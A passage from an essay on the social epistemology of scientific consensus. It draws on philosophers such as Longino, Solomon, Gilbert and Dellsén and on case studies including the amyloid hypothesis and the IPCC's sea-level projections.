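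In the trials, removing amyloid slowed the decline, which is evidence against the view that amyloid has nothing to do with the disease. Some people had expected that removing it would stop the disease, but it did not. Amyloid may be one cause among several, or treatment may have begun too late. Trials of both antibodies in people who have amyloid but no symptoms are a better test of the second explanation.

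So in 2026 the majority view looks partly right, and its supporters had good evidence for it from the start. That evidence justified giving amyloid the largest share of the money, but not shutting out other ideas, if that happened, because the genetic evidence never excluded other causes and the failed trials made them more plausible. Nobody knows whether a more open field would have found a better treatment by now. Researchers are at least testing alternatives. Of the 138 drugs that Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues counted in Alzheimer's trials in 2025, most targeted something other than amyloid.

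## Should scientists aim at consensus?

Philosophers disagree about whether scientists should pursue agreement, partly because "aiming at consensus" can mean different things. Suppose twelve specialists meet to decide whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. If their norm is to reach consensus, they keep arguing and testing until they agree. If it is to voice consensus, they publish a single statement and keep any doubts to themselves. If it is to defer to consensus, each specialist adopts whatever most of the others think. A panel can follow one of these norms without the others. For example, the twelve might argue for a week and then report that they still disagree, or they might within an hour sign a statement that half of them doubt.

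Expecting scientists to voice the consensus hides evidence that they still have. Expecting them to defer to it can do more harm, because they may never form their own judgements. Reaching consensus is harmless when the evidence persuades everyone, but when those who hold out are penalised, scientists agree because agreement is rewarded.

### Argument as a route to agreement

Helen Longino makes the best-known case for trying to reach agreement. Data support a theory only if we make certain background assumptions. Scientists seldom notice the biases in their own assumptions, but criticism from others can expose them. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, lists Longino's four conditions for such criticism to work: a community must have public venues for criticism, respond to it, have publicly recognised standards for judging theories, and let only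 ability and relevant expertise decide whose opinion counts. If a community meets these conditions, Longino regards its agreement as collective knowledge.

Longino is not defending conformity, since strong rewards for agreement would violate her conditions that scientists argue as equals and respond to criticism. A referee whose next job depends on the editor does not argue with him as an equal, and nobody can respond to criticism that the referee is afraid to make.

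Alvin Goldman objected that creationists with their own peer-reviewed journals could satisfy a loose reading of the conditions, while evolutionary biologists who ignore creationists would fail a strict one. Miriam Solomon and Alan Richardson added that scientists have gained knowledge without meeting the conditions, and that providing a place for criticism does not guarantee that anyone will criticise. They concluded that an account of knowledge must also address how good the resulting theory is.

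In *Social Empiricism* (2001), Solomon argued that a community often does better without agreement. She considered everything that draws scientists to a theory, from successful predictions to pride and ideology, and held that the influence of evidence should be spread fairly among the competing theories. Suppose theory A explains eight well-tested findings and theory B explains two others that A can't. On a crude reading of her rule, about a fifth of the scientists who are persuaded by evidence should favour B. Consensus is justified only when one theory has all the successes, which she thinks is rare.

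This argument is more convincing about research than about action, because laboratories in the same field can work on two different theories, but a doctor has to choose one treatment for each patient.

Solomon also argued that group discussion tends to produce groupthink and silence dissenters, so it is better to collect people's judgements separately and combine them. Miller describes the evidence as mixed. Some psychological studies found that discussion moves groups towards the truth, while others found that it makes them more extreme. Deborah Tollefsen's *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork* (2006) takes a middle position, arguing from how small research teams work that such teams can limit groupthink. Discussion also lets people share information, which averaging their judgements does not. If eleven of the twelve specialists rely on a study with a faulty control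 group and the twelfth knows about the fault, she can tell them.

Solomon's most practical target was the consensus conferences run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). As Miller reports her argument, a conference is premature while the evidence is weak and adds nothing once it is clear, and the NIH usually missed the period in between, the only time a conference helps. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel replied that such conferences can answer policy questions that ordinary research does not address. The 1994 panel on stomach ulcers gives some support to both sides. The Austrian trial of antibiotics had appeared the year before, so the panel discovered little, but it gave doctors a public recommendation.

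### Agreement as a promise

Margaret Gilbert thinks a group can acquire a duty to agree without anyone intending it. *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change* (Andersen 2017) explains her account with an example. One person says "What a lovely day!" and another replies "Yes, indeed!" According to Gilbert, they have now made a joint commitment to act as a single believer would. Neither has to believe it privately, as long as each has openly let the view stand as theirs. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, and if one starts complaining about the weather, the other has the standing to object.

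In a scientific community with such a commitment, a dissenter disagrees with her colleagues and also breaks a duty to them. They may rebuke or even ostracise her. Gilbert thinks members may therefore ignore evidence against the shared view and stop following up their own doubts. A norm of voicing consensus would then eventually affect what people investigate.

*Collective Belief, Kuhn, and the String Theory Community* (Weatherall and Gilbert, 2015) applies the idea to string theorists, physicists who try to explain all particles and forces as tiny vibrating strings. It draws on *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), in which the physicist Lee Smolin described string theorists as unusually uniform in their views and quick to disregard outsiders. Weatherall and Gilbert argue that a joint commitment would explain these features well. But they rely on one critic's account, and shared training or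 competition for the same few jobs might produce the same behaviour.

Andersen accepts that small groups make joint commitments but doubts that whole communities often do. Scientists rarely need to state what their field believes, and if nearly all of them already believe something, they have little reason to commit themselves to it as well. Her best candidate for a community-wide commitment is the 1994 ulcer statement, which a panel of 14 wrote after hearing 22 speakers, but even that panel called its statement a snapshot in time. Andersen also points out that if scientific norms are joint commitments, as Gilbert holds, then scientists are also committed to sharing contrary evidence. A scientist who finds such evidence has to break either that commitment or her commitment to the group's belief, and she may not stay silent. A chapter in a collection edited by Wray (2024) argues that the weight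 of the evidence constrains a group's beliefs more than any joint commitment does.

If Gilbert is right, outsiders should be important in changing a field because they haven't committed themselves to its claims. Outsiders did publish more after star scientists died, but Andersen has a simpler explanation for their role: people with different training see problems differently. She thinks the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because scientists will resist evidence against a claim they all rely on whether or not they have committed themselves to it. Records of scientists accusing a colleague of disloyalty when they could have accused her of a mistake would support Gilbert's explanation.

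### What experts owe to outsiders

A scientist whose equally competent colleagues all disagree with her has good reason to suspect that she is wrong. In *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, Dellsén accepts that this puts pressure on her to defer, but he argues that a community reaches more reliable conclusions when its experts do not automatically defer to the majority. If they did defer, outsiders who count experts would mistake copied opinions for independent ones, as with the copied panel in the first section.

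No scientist can check everything, but Dellsén asks for independence only within a scientist's own expertise. Even there, a scientist who ignores her colleagues' opinions may end up with less accurate beliefs. One solution is for her to give two answers, one based on her own reading of the evidence and one that also takes her colleagues' opinions into account. She can act on the second, while outsiders use the first to count how many scientists agree.

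In *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind*, Hrishikesh Joshi calls the facts, ideas and perspectives in circulation in a society its "epistemic commons". He argues that social pressure damages this shared resource, much as overfishing damages the sea, by leading people to withhold evidence. Suppose researchers have done ten studies that support a claim and ten that count against it. Each supporting study doubles the odds that the claim is true, and each opposing one halves them, so they cancel out. If researchers withhold six of the opposing studies, a reader who starts with even odds and correctly weighs everything in print will put the odds at 64 to 1 in favour. She cannot tell from the published studies that others are missing.

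Joshi concludes that people have a duty to share evidence that social pressure discourages, unless doing so would harm them too much. Someone who benefits from other people's frankness but never speaks up is a free rider. Nobody has to speak up on every issue, but scientists with tenure can safely do so more often. They can also do unpopular research, which Joshi thinks is especially valuable because the first article defending a neglected view adds far more than the thousandth article against it.

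He goes further and says that we cannot take a community's output seriously, or should at least be very wary of it, if its members are under pressure not to support certain conclusions. That could lead people to reject correct conclusions, because a majority can punish dissenters and still be right, as the case of HIV showed.

More speech can also damage the shared stock of evidence. Companies have paid for research meant to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking and on climate change. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed that dissent is harmful when four conditions all hold: wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, it puts the risks to producers ahead of the risks to the public, and the two kinds of risk fall largely on different people. A psychologist who reports a failed replication meets at most the first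 of these conditions, so people can accept Joshi's duty without welcoming every dissenter.

### When outsiders can trust a consensus

Miller proposes asking what best explains an agreement. If we can rule out luck, systematic deception and motives other than truth, the most likely remaining explanation is knowledge. He looks for three signs that an agreement rests on knowledge: the scientists use terms in the same way and share basic assumptions, several kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and the people who agree are socially diverse. To show why diversity matters, he imagines that studies of cells, animals and human populations all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but that tobacco companies paid for every study.

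Jacob Stegenga thinks stricter methods of assessing evidence could replace social diversity. A bigger problem here is that diversity does not rule out a reward that everyone receives. Men and women, conservatives and liberals, and scientists in several countries may all need good reports from the same few referees. Aviezer Tucker's test comes closer to detecting such a reward, because it requires that nobody coerced the scientists and that no shared interest or power relationship could explain their agreement. Miller replies that even then, unrelated influences may happen to push people the same way. For example, leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about basic doctrine but all reject homosexuality.

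Peter Vickers offers a simpler test in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). He argues that outsiders can rely on a claim if at least 95% of the relevant scientists in a large, international and diverse community would call it an established fact. Many theories that scientists later abandoned never had such support. Rewarding agreement could help a claim pass this test, since the test measures what scientists are willing to say. But a powerful group will find it harder to control careers in thirty countries than in a small specialty. The historical record is also less clear than the 95% figure suggests, because hardly anyone surveyed scientists' opinions before the late twentieth century.

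Dellsén argues that, on complex questions, a consensus with a few dissenters is usually better evidence than unanimity. Unanimity may be a sign that the experts followed one another, as with the panels in the first section.

Unanimity is more suspicious when the question is harder. If 100 independent experts are each right 99.9% of the time, they will all agree about 90% of the time, so it is not suspicious that chemists all agree that water contains hydrogen. If each expert is right 90% of the time, they will all agree on only about one question in 38,000.

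Disagreement about related questions can be reassuring too. Dellsén points out that climate scientists argue about many details of how warming happens, which suggests they use varied evidence and are willing to contradict one another. Outsiders can notice such arguments without understanding the science. However, if journalists began to treat a few dissenters as proof of independence, a field could easily provide some in order to appear independent.

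### Speaking with one voice

A common statement has practical uses. Patients need treatment and governments have to decide how high to build sea walls before scientists have settled every dispute. Hawks notes in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* that many people are more receptive to a scientific idea when they hear that scientists agree on it. Companies can also use open disagreement to delay regulation.

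Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann warn that if politicians wait for scientists to present a united front before acting, they set a standard that science often can't meet and give scientists a reason to silence legitimate dissent. John Beatty describes how experts may hide their disagreements to protect their reputations or public trust.

Beatty and Alfred Moore (2010) suggested a way for a group to speak together without hiding dissent. Its members would agree that they had considered the question properly and that a certain conclusion could stand as the group's view, while those who still disagreed could say so. The panel on the pregnancy drug might report that ten members think the drug is safe, that two think the data on birth weight are too thin, and that all twelve think the panel examined those data fairly. A doctor would learn more from this than from a statement that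 the panel considers the drug safe. But members could come under pressure to approve the procedure, just as they now do to approve the conclusion. Miller thinks it remains to be seen whether the proposal would work.

In *Minority Reports*, Dang (2023) argues that when a group fails to agree, it should not simply publish the majority's view, because this can hide the reasons and evidence behind the different positions.

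### Climate panels and the ice sheets

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, depends heavily on agreement among its authors. In 2001 it projected that sea level would rise 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. It expected the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres, to remain stable until then. Researchers soon saw parts of the ice sheets losing ice faster than expected. In early 2002 a large section of Larsen B, a floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Computer models of ice sheets could not reproduce this behaviour.

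The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres. The upper figure was lower than in the previous report, although scientists had become less certain about the ice. The range left out any further acceleration in ice flow because the authors saw no consensus on how large it would be. The text of the summary did say that faster flow could add 10 to 20 centimetres and that the authors could not rule out larger values.

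Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the emphasis on agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. Michael Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports. Solomon, Alley and three colleagues, in *A closer look at the IPCC report*, called the article misleading and pointed to the warnings in the report's text. Susan Solomon, a climate scientist (not the philosopher), had helped to lead the 2007 assessment. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), in *Response*, answered that numbers in a prominent table grab attention while readers often ignore the qualifications. People were already citing the maximum of 59 centimetres without them.

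Naomi Oreskes, Oppenheimer and Dale Jamieson later studied several scientific assessments for their book *Discerning Experts*. Their 2019 summary, Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, explains how a wish to speak with one voice can lower an estimate. Suppose most experts think a quantity lies between 1 and 10, but some think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts that 1 to 10 is possible, so the group reports that range. If eight experts in ten have a best guess of 5 and two have a best guess of 100, a planner who gave them equal weight would use 24, more than twice the top of the reported range. Reporting only the values everyone accepts leaves out whichever end of the range is disputed, which for sea level was the dangerous high end.

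Agreement was probably not the only cause. For *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed people involved in the 2007 report and examined its documents. They found that the earlier consensus on West Antarctica collapsed mainly because of new observations, and that changes in the writing teams and chapters added to the difficulty. The people they interviewed never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 account, which says that the wish to speak with one voice was strong in the same debate. Perhaps the report's writers wanted a common statement without anyone pressing them for one. They still left a number out of the main range because they disagreed about the ice, rather than pretending to agree.

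Scientists may also have had personal reasons for caution. According to the Scientific American article, many feared losing credibility if they overestimated a threat but expected little harm from underestimating it. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) suspected that researchers who played down the dangers had been more successful at winning funding since the late 1970s, when John Mercer warned that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate. That would be a reward for caution, but Hansen offered it as an impression, without figures. Oreskes and her co-authors think ordinary academic life favours criticism and dissent, so the same scientist may face opposite incentives in her own research and on an assessment panel.

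We can't yet say how much too low the 2007 range was, because most of the century is still to come. *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections* (Kopp, DeConto and colleagues, 2017) found that Antarctica's present retreat is weak evidence of how it will retreat late in the century. *Discerning Experts* found similar underestimates in assessments of acid rain and the ozone hole. But climate scientists do not underestimate everything. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, researchers who reviewed the op-ed said that ice was melting faster than expected while many other changes were happening about as predicted.

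The problem with the 2007 report seems to have been how the IPCC presented its conclusions. The scientists who wrote it were still thinking for themselves, and the detailed chapters discussed the uncertainties that the main figures left out. Oppenheimer suggested asking small groups of experts for their own probabilities, which would have recovered some of that information. He told Peck (2007), in the interview *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, that he fully expected opponents of climate science to exploit open disagreement, but thought that letting this fear stop scientists from learning would be worse.

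The IPCC has since moved towards showing policymakers extreme possibilities on which experts have not agreed. In its 2021 report, it projected a likely sea-level rise of 28 to 101 centimetres by 2100, depending on emissions. It added in the summary that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres if emissions were very high, though it had low confidence in that figure.

### "Convergence of evidence"

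In 2025 Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, proposed replacing the phrase "scientific consensus" with "convergence of evidence". He argued that scientists use "consensus" to mean that "evidence from independent lines of inquiry leads collectively toward the same conclusion", but the public takes it to mean something like an opinion poll, which opponents can discredit by finding a few scientists who disagree.

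4gravitons' *There Is No Shortcut to Saying What You Mean* (2025) explains that "convergence of evidence", the phrase Thorp suggested in place of "scientific consensus", is meant to show that a conclusion rests on more than social pressure. The phrase was more popular in the 1950s, and "scientific consensus" became common in the 1980s and 1990s, when social scientists were studying the social reasons why scientists agree. *'Scientific Consensus'*, from the American advocacy group ACSH, welcomed Thorp's suggestion because "consensus" can sound like an order to be quiet. The New Atlantis has defended consensus as part of science's earned authority, but objected to people using it to stifle debate.

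Hawks, an anthropologist, doubts that the change would help. Researchers in one field often have the same advisers, funders and reviewers, so they choose similar tests from the start, which may make their results converge. He prefers William Whewell's nineteenth-century term "consilience", which means that evidence of different kinds fits the same theory. Charles Darwin, for example, drew on animal breeding, geology and the distribution of species. Evidence from different fields is less likely to share a mistake or depend on the approval of the same people.

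But the public can't easily check for consilience either. Dellsén notes that most people don't know what the lines of evidence for climate change are, how different they are or how different they need to be. Someone who hears that the evidence converges will usually have to ask whether the experts agree that it does.
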